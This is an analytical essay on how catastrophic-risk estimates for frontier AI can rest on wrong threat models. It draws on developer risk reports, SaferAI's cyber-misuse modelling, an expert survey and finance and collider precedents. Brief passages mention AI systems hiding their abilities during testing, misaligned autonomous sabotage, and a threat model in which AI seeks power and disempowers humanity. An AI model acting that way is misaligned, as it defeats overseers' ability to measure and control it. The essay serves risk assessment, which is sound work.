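# Accounting for threat-model misspecification in estimates of catastrophic AI risk

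## Threat models, risk estimates and the risk that the model is wrong

Estimates of catastrophic risk from frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose systems) give the chance that such a system will cause or enable harm on a very large scale. Developers use these estimates to decide whether to release a system, and with which precautions. Every estimate rests on a threat model, which is an account of how a harm comes about: the actor or system that causes it, the steps, the safeguards in the way and the resulting damage. If that account is wrong, the estimate can be off by a large factor even if all the arithmetic is right. It is hard to find out how large the error is, because nobody can list the mistakes they haven't noticed. Finance has faced a version of this problem for decades, and has developed measures of model uncertainty and rules for making decisions under that uncertainty,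 which may apply to AI at least in part.

### The vocabulary of a risk estimate

The *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains a fairly typical threat model. Individuals or small groups with limited resources use an AI model to gain access to chemical or biological weapons, which then cause catastrophic harm. The safeguards against this are classifiers that screen conversations in real time, vetting of the users whom Anthropic exempts from those classifiers, and controls against theft of the AI model.

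Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) discusses two threat models that are very different from this one. In the first, highly capable future systems seek and acquire power, then use it to disempower or kill humanity. In the second, which is the paper's focus, disinformation, wider access to weapons, growing inequality and other harms aggravate one another until they add up to a catastrophe, with no single attacker or attack. A safeguard that works well against the lone weapon-maker may do nothing to prevent this.

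An estimate's main model is the threat model it rests on (called the nominal, baseline or reference model in finance). The stated risk is the probability or expected loss calculated as though the main model were right. Developers often state it in words. In February 2026, Anthropic put the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones at "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August 2026, the company raised its estimate for misalignment (a system acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

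A risk estimate is of little use without a tolerance to compare it with, meaning the highest risk that a developer or regulator has decided to accept. A regulator that accepts at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of some catastrophe each year has an annual tolerance of 0.001. Real tolerances are usually vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded developers' published safety policies, gave OpenAI 16% for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI earned partial credit for defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but the grader objected that it had not explicitly tied its thresholds to that definition. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, includes much smaller harms, starting at a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion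 in losses. OpenAI therefore works with two definitions of the damage, and a probability computed for one can't be compared with a tolerance meant for the other.

Developers attach most of their commitments to capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or stopping. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, but in 2026 it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

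A threshold of this kind limits what an AI model can do, which limits risk only if the threat model behind the threshold is right about which abilities matter. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticizes current frameworks for measuring capability but not the risk itself. Developers sometimes find that a threshold is in the wrong place. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

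The last basic term, "safety case", comes from older safety-critical industries. It means a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A very small one might argue that an attacker has to get past four safeguards, that each fails one year in ten, and that they fail independently, so the yearly risk is one in ten thousand, which is below the tolerance. Each step needs evidence, and a reader can challenge each one separately. Early in 2026, Anthropic's policy called for something similar once a model crossed a certain threshold for automating AI research. This "affirmative case" would identify the main misalignment risks and explain how the company had mitigated them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had already practised for such obligations in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the models deployed in summer 2025.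 They concluded that the risk of misaligned autonomous actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible, and published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by the outside evaluator METR.

### What the estimate is conditional on

Bales points out that someone building a threat model about the future can either assess how plausible its assumptions are or take them as true, which makes the whole assessment conditional on them. He takes them as true, assuming that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will stay slow enough for people to respond to it, and that no AI agent will pursue its goals insatiably. Someone who rejects the assumption about the pace of change can accept every later step of his argument and still not know how worried to be.

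A numerical risk estimate also depends on the main model. If M means that the main model is right and C means that the catastrophe happens, the stated risk is P(C | M), the probability of catastrophe given that the main model is right. Someone deciding whether to release the system needs the unconditional probability, P(C). The two differ when there is misspecification, meaning a difference between the main model and reality large enough to change the risk that matters for the decision. The definition excludes smaller differences because every model is wrong about something. For example, a threat model that overlooks a way around the safeguards is misspecified, but one that misjudges which programming language an attacker will use is merely inaccurate if the safeguards work equally well either way.

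Second-order risk is the additional risk that arises because the main model may be misspecified. It can be negative, since a developer may underrate its own safeguards. But a small risk estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. An estimate of 0.0001, for example, can be too high by at most 0.0001 but too low by almost 1. So doubt about the main model should raise the estimate, unless there is reason to think the model's errors mostly overstate the risk.

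### Unknown outcomes and unknown probabilities

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) draws the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured because the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases is known, either from calculation, as with a fair die, or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" where no such group exists, generally because the situation is highly unusual. By his test, a catastrophe caused by a new kind of AI system is almost entirely a matter of uncertainty, because there is no large set of earlier cases from which to estimate its probability. In AI safety, "risk" covers both, as it does below.

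Knight wrote that when a person faces one isolated case, it makes no difference to their conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because people express their opinion as a probability anyway and treat it like any other. He also allowed that a person may doubt the validity of their own estimate, so that the uncertainty they feel is the product of two ratios. A developer that reports a low risk "with substantial uncertainty" is in much the same position.

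Forty years later, Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that the difference matters even in a single bet. In one of the paper's thought experiments, two urns hold 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet on the color of one ball pays $100. Most people whom Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from Urn II when betting on red, and also when betting on black. No assignment of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely from Urn II than from Urn I, and the second implies the same for black, but the probabilities of red and black must add up to 1 in each urn.

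Ellsberg called the condition of Urn I ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities are right rather than about outcomes whose probabilities are known. His subjects included leading decision theorists. The answers violated Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, and Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg tested him. Ellsberg observed that many people in such situations act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than they estimate, though they don't expect the worst. That is very close to adding a safety margin to a stated risk. But a minority preferred the unknown urn, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable, so it doesn't follow that everyone should add one.

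On Savage's view, a rational person can always assign probabilities to the rival models and use them to average the models' estimates into one number, so ambiguity is just more risk. The opposing view is that these probabilities are often made up, and that when they are, a decision should hold up under several models instead of relying on an average of them. Most methods for dealing with model error lean toward one of these views, and they can give very different answers about the same system.

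### A fictional case with three rival models

A small example shows how different. Suppose that a system causes catastrophe in a given year only if four safeguards all fail. Each fails with probability 0.1, and the developer treats the failures as independent, so it multiplies:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

The stated risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. The tolerance is 1 in 1,000 a year, so the system passes by a factor of ten. These numbers and those for the two rival models below are invented, and later sections reuse them.

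In October 2024 Anthropic described a plan with this structure. It had four layers of protection against misuse: access controls, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring after the fact, and a system for detecting successful circumventions and responding rapidly. Each layer was meant to catch what the earlier ones missed, but Anthropic gave no failure probabilities for them.

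Suppose that people inside and outside the fictional developer disagree about the threat model and have proposed three accounts. Together, these accounts form a model set, the collection of rival models over which a method can average or take the worst case.

| Threat model | What it assumes | Yearly risk | Compared with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Four independent safeguards, each failing with probability 0.1 | 0.0001 | One tenth |
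| Stronger safeguards | Four independent safeguards that fail less often than the developer thinks | 0.00001 | One hundredth |
| Shared weakness | Some flaw can defeat all four safeguards together | 0.005 | Five times |

The stronger-safeguards model would hold if each safeguard failed with a probability of about 0.056 instead of 0.1. One way to arrive at the shared-weakness model's figure is to suppose that a single flaw disables every safeguard at once in roughly one year out of 200, and that the developer's own calculation is correct in all other years. Anthropic's plan suggests how this could happen. The company meant to update its real-time classifiers with data from the slower monitoring, among other sources. This is sensible, but it also means that the classifiers might keep missing attacks that the monitoring misses.

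The evidence a developer would normally have does little to distinguish the main model from the shared-weakness model. Each safeguard taken alone would fail in about 10.4% of years under the shared-weakness model and 10% under the main model, a difference that ordinary testing of one safeguard at a time would miss. A record without catastrophes does not help much either, because the probability of ten such years is 99.9% under the main model and about 95% under the shared-weakness model.

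Yet the decision depends on which model is right, because two of the three put the system comfortably within the tolerance and the third puts it well outside. If the stronger-safeguards model is correct, the developer has overstated the yearly risk by 0.00009, whereas if the shared-weakness model is correct, it has understated the risk by 0.0049, more than fifty times as much. A simple vote among the models would approve the system, but it would be a poor way to decide because it ignores the size of these errors.

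### Why look to finance

Banks have had to quantify this sort of error because it cost them money. Cont (2006), in *Model uncertainty and its impact on the pricing of derivative instruments*, describes two cases from 1997. Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi announced that it had lost $83 million because an internal model had overvalued a portfolio of swaps and options on US interest rates. A few weeks later, NatWest Capital Markets announced a £50 million loss from another mispriced portfolio of interest-rate contracts. Cont also cites a report that attributed $5 billion of derivatives losses in 1999 to model risk.

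Cont wanted to answer three questions with numbers. How sensitive is a given figure to the choice of model? How large is the model uncertainty compared with the risk that the model already describes? Can an institution set money aside for it, as it does for ordinary losses? A reviewer of the fictional case would ask similar questions. Cont also noticed that practitioners average over scenarios when they measure market risk but turn to worst cases, such as stress tests, when they doubt the model itself, so they had arrived at something like Ellsberg's distinction in practice.

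In finance, a bank can check a pricing model against market prices and learn from frequent losses how wrong its models tend to be. AI catastrophes have no reliable market price, and there is no series of past catastrophes to count. A method that depends on market prices or frequent losses needs a substitute for them before anyone can use it on the four safeguards.

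## How frontier AI risk estimates are built and where they can go wrong

The stated risk in the fictional case is a product of four numbers. Real estimates take more work, but most still rely on multiplication. One of the few published methods detailed enough to examine closely comes from the research organization SaferAI. Its December 2025 paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, defines risk as the product of three terms: how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, how likely the sequence is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does.

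### From a scenario to a number

The first step is to choose scenarios, each of which combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, the standard lists that SaferAI used give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so SaferAI keeps a small set, mostly attacks that are plausible and have happened before. It admits that this favors familiar attacks, but argues that entirely new kinds probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

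The second step breaks each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate. For deliberate misuse, these are:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, given that the earlier steps worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year. Each attempt has three steps with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and each success costs the victim $1 million. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.02, and the expected harm is $20 million a year.

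Modelers have to use their judgment about how finely to divide an attack. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests. But every division commits the modeler to particular routes, and an expert who judged the attack as a whole might have considered others.

Third, SaferAI uses incident reports and historical rates to estimate these quantities for a baseline world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then review the values. To check that such reviews work, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the exercise involved only one reviewer and didn't test whether he would notice a missing step.

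The fourth and fifth steps account for AI. For each quantity, SaferAI picks a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that seems relevant. It then asks experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and to estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a given type of malware. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers. The result is a curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability. Since experts are scarce and the work can take them weeks, SaferAI also experiments with using language models as simulated experts.

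In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and calculates the total. It repeats this many times, a technique known as Monte Carlo simulation, and the spread of the totals is the uncertainty range. Taking all the values in a draw from the same expert is a good idea because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them, and mixing experts within a draw would hide how far apart their totals are.

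### Nine cyber-misuse scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. They range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' tactics. The test scores come from two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 tasks that use real software vulnerabilities.

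They estimated the expected yearly damage in each scenario at three levels of AI ability. The first was the baseline, and the second was the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The third was a hypothetical system that reliably solves every task in both. In seven of the nine scenarios, the October 2025 AI raised the expected damage above the baseline, with the largest proportional increase in phishing. The hypothetical system raised the estimates considerably further.

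Murray and colleagues call an increase of this sort uplift, and distinguish three kinds:

- Efficacy uplift is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it.
- Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI (attackers times attempts), divided by the number without it.
- Target uplift is a shift toward larger or better-defended victims. It has no formula, so they looked for it by comparing the paired scenarios with small and large targets.

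If AI doubles the probability of the last step to 0.2 in the invented example and lets each group make 15 attempts instead of 10, efficacy uplift is 2, volume uplift is 1.5, and the expected harm triples to $60 million. In the actual study, the AI of October 2025 made attacks more likely to succeed in seven scenarios, all except data breaches and state espionage. Volume uplift was largest for phishing and data breaches. The study found no clear target uplift in the ransomware scenarios but some hint of it in the infrastructure scenarios, where the number of attackers targeting large facilities grew faster than the number targeting small ones.

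These estimates depend heavily on who made them. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five invented experts. One human expert then checked the model's values for anything implausible.

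On the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the team ran both sets of answers through the whole calculation, the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. In the fictional case, an error of that size would use up the margin between the stated risk and the tolerance.

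The language model also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the question stipulated that such a system could solve all the easier ones too. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, the expected damage with the AI of October 2025 was below the baseline. The explanation it generated was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the drop was an artifact, because the language model tended to return narrow, symmetrical ranges where the baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, which lowered the average.

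Murray and colleagues warn that the language model's totals may be systematically too low, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They think the results are better suited to comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to strengthen first. That seems right, though even the comparisons between scenarios depend mostly on the language model.

### Asking experts for the answer directly

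The alternative is to skip the steps and ask people how likely the outcome is. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey led from MIT and the University of Queensland. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and participants could revise their answers after seeing what others had written. The survey covered 24 risks. For each risk on which they had relevant knowledge, participants distributed 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

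They did so under two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumes that organizations and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. "Pragmatic mitigations" assumes that they make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Catastrophic harm means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey, gives the collapse of democratic norms as an example of such intangible harm.

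| Risk | Catastrophe within five years, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These are averages over the experts who rated each risk. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. Even with mitigations, none fell below 5%.

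A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant, or 47 times the tolerance in the fictional case. The comparison is loose because the survey covers all the AI in the world, while the fictional tolerance applies to one system. Estimates also depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They note that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though one of these tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths.

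The survey's uncertainty ranges measure something different from those in the cyber study. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, which means resampling the panel's answers many times to see how much the average varies. The interval therefore reflects only chance differences in who was on the panel. If the panel as a whole is too worried, the interval will be too high, and Saeri and colleagues give reasons to suspect this. Specialists often give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues.

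Direct judgment is hard to check. Two experts who both answer 20% may have imagined quite different routes to catastrophe, and a reader can't dispute a step that nobody wrote down. But their answers can include routes that no one has modeled. SaferAI's method lets a critic point to the exact number that looks wrong, but its estimate leaves out any risk from outside the scenario.

### Six places where an error can enter

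It helps to sort misspecification by where it enters the estimate, because the published ranges allow for some errors and ignore others.

| Where the error enters | Example | Does the cyber study's range cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| A parameter | A filter misses 20% of dangerous requests, and the developer assumed 10% | Yes, if the experts' ranges are wide enough |
| The actor or motive | A developer prepares for lone amateurs, and a state-backed group attacks | No |
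| The link from test score to real ability | An AI system does badly at hacking puzzles but writes very convincing phishing emails | Partly |
| The dependence between steps | One trick gets past both the filter and the monitoring | Mostly not |
| A missing pathway | A thief copies the AI model and runs it with no safeguards at all | No |
| A world that changes after the estimate | Someone releases a free tool that automates the hardest step of an attack | Mostly not |

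When people talk about uncertainty, they usually mean wrong parameters, which may be the least worrying kind of error. In the fictional case, if one of the four safeguards were completely useless, the yearly risk would rise only to the tolerance of 0.001. If the errors were spread evenly over all four, each safeguard would have to fail with a probability of about 0.18, instead of 0.1, to reach the same risk.

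An error in the link from tests to reality is worse, because it can distort many parameters at once and in the same direction. Suppose the developer's testers are less persistent than real attackers, so every safeguard seems half as likely to fail as it really is. Each then fails with probability 0.2, and the risk is 0.0016, which is sixteen times the stated figure and above the tolerance. Under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out everything an AI system can do, has this kind of effect. It happens when the testers don't try hard enough or the system hides its abilities. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, a proper allowance for under-elicitation would outweigh every other parameter, but the method doesn't yet include one and treats the test results as accurate. The cyber study's ranges include the experts' doubts about what a given score implies for real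 attacks, which is why its entry in the table is "partly".

For their phishing scenario, Murray and colleagues had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access), so they extrapolated from tests of hacking skill, which have little to do with phishing. This scenario had the largest uplift from the AI of October 2025.

The number of attackers is a parameter with a range, which allows for a miscount, but the type of attacker and the measure of harm are fixed within each scenario. Harm is measured in money, which suits extortionists better than attackers who want to kill people. Errors about attackers can also make a risk look too large. The cyber study assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's abilities, and this assumption makes its estimates too high if a developer's safeguards keep some of them out.

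SaferAI's study accounts for some dependence between steps. Experts estimate each step assuming the previous one succeeded, and the same test scores inform the estimates for several steps. But in the simulation, the number of attackers doesn't grow as attacks get easier, although one would expect it to. For simplicity, SaferAI also set to zero the term that would normally represent causes outside the model, so the estimates make no allowance for missing pathways.

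The method only partly accounts for change over time. When a better AI system appears, a user can look up its score on the curve and read off a new estimate. But the figures for the AI of October 2025 are now more than a year old, and the curve holds the rest of the world constant. Murray and colleagues left out any response from defenders, reasoning that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster.

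The survey's intervals don't cover any of the six. An expert may well have allowed for all of them when distributing the 100 points, but nobody can tell from the answers.

### What developers publish

Most developers' safety policies contain much less than this. When *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them, Meta scored highest for risk modeling, with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The rest scored between 4% and 29%. Meta describes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome it wants to prevent. xAI sets out five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The reviewers found no other published risk model in any of the policies. None of the twelve gives probabilities or severities for its threat models, so an outsider can't tell how much an error in one would matter.

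The review also found gaps that correspond to particular kinds of misspecification. No developer scored above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it hadn't already identified, which is the most obvious way to avoid missing pathways. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside their own systems, such as more skillful attackers. None made a full case that the safeguards it requires at each capability threshold would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, though Google DeepMind came closest, with 50%.

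These grades measure developers' written commitments, and a company may do more in private than it publishes. Anthropic's grade is for a policy from May 2025, which it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI carried out the review using criteria drawn from a risk management approach that its own staff helped develop, so a low grade partly means that a developer doesn't follow that approach. Still, whether a document contains a probability depends little on the reviewer's judgment.

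In April 2026, a larger group that included a SaferAI researcher reached a compatible diagnosis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a literature survey, notes that many developers' policies concentrate on what an AI system can do and pay less attention to who has access to it or what it is connected to. The survey also raises doubts about the data available for better estimates. Many AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports, so they may contain the most publicized events rather than the likeliest or most severe. Many safeguards are too new to have a sustained record in real use. A developer that puts a safeguard's failure probability at 0.1, as in the fictional case, would have little operating experience to support that figure.

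Ziosi and colleagues were also concerned about marginal risk, the extra risk a system adds to a baseline. Developers increasingly rely on it, but they use different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves up with each release, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer with a tolerance of 0.001 a year releases ten systems, each adding 0.0002 to the yearly risk of the one before. Each release looks acceptable compared with the last, but together they add 0.002, twice the tolerance.

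## The chance that the safety argument itself is unsound

A reviewer can check an estimate for each of the six kinds of misspecification and still miss something. A cruder approach is to assign a probability to the whole argument being wrong, for whatever reason, and see what that does to the risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed this for catastrophes whose stated probabilities are very low. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

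P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the stated risk. The formula is a basic rule of probability, so the disagreements are about its other inputs, which are the probability that the argument is unsound and the probability of catastrophe if it is.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, and puts the chance of catastrophe if it is unsound at one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is then about one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. A reported probability of zero has the same problem, because it is also conditional on the argument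 being sound.

### How often arguments turn out to be flawed

Ord and colleagues thought one in a thousand was a rather optimistic estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. They cited a study by Cokol and colleagues of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted only about 6 papers in 100,000, but Cokol's team estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher.

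To make P(A) easier to estimate, they split it into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

For an asteroid that might hit the Earth, the theory is Newtonian gravity. The model specifies which bodies to include and where they are, and the calculation uses that to produce a probability of impact. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newtonian gravity is not exactly right, but it is adequate for most asteroids.

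The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how a model can fail even when the theory is good. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. By contrast, Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because the theory itself was incomplete, since nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

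To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues looked at hospitals, where staff do simple arithmetic with lives at stake and get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but perhaps not by many orders of magnitude, so Ord and colleagues considered a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation reasonable. Arithmetic slips fall under none of the six kinds of misspecification, so they are an additional source of error. AI risk estimates also have no theory as well established as Newtonian gravity to start from, which suggests that error rates from the hard sciences are too low for them.

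An official figure can also be far more optimistic than the estimates of the people who know the system best. After the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers said they had aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). The engineers Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who gave the engineers' figure only a 1% chance of being right, and otherwise trusted the managers, would have estimated the risk at about 1 in 9,000, eleven times the managers' figure.

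### The collider safety reports

Around 2000, some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the Earth into the same kind of matter. Dar and colleagues used astronomical observations to argue that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the stated bound.

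The argument was flawed because it treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, even in a universe where most are destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original bound. The safety argument was unsound, but as far as anyone can tell its conclusion was right, which is a good reason not to take an unsound argument to mean that the system is dangerous.

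A second group, Busza and colleagues, derived several bounds on the risk from RHIC's planned ten years of operation. According to Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, they said a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", though the outcome was the destruction of the Earth. They withdrew the remark after he objected, and tightened the bound to about 1 in 100,000, which would still allow 60,000 expected deaths in a population of 6 billion. Kent stresses that these are upper bounds and that the real risk may be zero. His paper misstated the group's most conservative bound by a factor of two, an error he corrected in 2015.

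The main worry about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was that it might create black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) traces how the safety argument kept changing. In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might. A 2003 CERN report relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate, but a pioneer of that theory questioned it the next year. A 2008 paper then made a new argument, based partly on the survival of certain stars.

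Johnson thinks this pattern could mean that the research was aimed at a conclusion chosen beforehand, and he quotes a CERN theorist who called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". An AI developer that writes its own safety case has a similar conflict of interest. Ord and colleagues judged the 2008 paper more favorably because it gave several arguments in sequence, each of which still held if the previous one failed.

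### A break-even point for the fictional case

The fictional developer reports a yearly risk of 0.0001. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its argument is unsound, and that the yearly risk would then be 1%:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595

The risk is now about 0.0006, six times the stated figure but still within the tolerance of 0.001. It would exceed the tolerance if the chance of unsoundness were above about 9%. In general,

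break-even P(not A) = (tolerance − stated risk) / (P(X \| not A) − stated risk)

Here that is 0.0009 / 0.0099, or 9.1%. A developer can publish this figure without having any idea how likely its argument is to be unsound. The reader then only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 9%, which is much easier than estimating it. The answer does depend on the risk if the argument fails, so a developer should report several values:

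| Yearly risk if the argument is unsound | Chance of unsoundness at which the tolerance is reached |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 0.5% (as in the shared-weakness model) | 18% |
| 1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 0.09% |

Ord and colleagues made a similar calculation for the LHC, but solved for the chance of disaster if the safety argument is unsound. That chance would have to be below 0.15% if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a 1-in-10,000 chance of being unsound. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

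Under this formula, a second argument for safety can reduce the corrected risk more than another safeguard would. A fifth independent safeguard, also with a failure probability of 0.1, would cut the stated risk tenfold, but the corrected risk would only fall from about 0.0006 to 0.0005. If the developer instead found a second argument for the same stated risk, also with a 5% chance of being unsound and independent of the first, the chance that both were unsound would be only 0.25%, and the corrected risk would fall to about 0.00013. Real arguments are rarely so independent. Kent notes that the bounds on RHIC's risk from astronomical evidence relied partly on the same theory as the theoretical case for its safety, so one mistake could have undermined both.

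We can't tell from historical error rates whether the system passes. The adjusted retraction rate of 0.1–1% is well below 9%. But in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which Ord and colleagues also cite, about 11% of statistical results had errors, mostly in rounding and transcription. If "unsound" includes every small slip, P(not A) is high but P(X | not A) is low, because most slips are harmless. If it includes only serious flaws, the reverse is true. A reviewer can use either definition, but taking the high value from each will greatly overstate the risk.

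### Objections to the correction

Ord and colleagues considered the objection that errors can make a risk look too high as well as too low. They replied that very small estimates have far more room to be too low than too high. This is convincing for the fictional case, but it is weaker if a developer has deliberately chosen pessimistic values throughout, since the stated figure may then be well above the developer's best estimate.

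A second objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, because no argument can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two possibilities cancel out. This answer doesn't apply to an AI system that has a plausible route to catastrophe. Even there, the correction doesn't forbid everything, because the tolerance in the fictional case is moderate enough that an argument with a 5% chance of being unsound still passes. The correction could be prohibitive under much stricter tolerances, such as the limit of one in a million billion per year that Kent derived for human extinction from British rules on radioactive waste. Kent replied that people should try to meet strict limits before declaring them impossible.

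Ord and colleagues admit that their argument also applies to itself. They reply that even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk becomes about one in ten million instead of one in a million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. The reply succeeds. In the fictional case, the same 90% doubt would leave a risk of about 0.00015.

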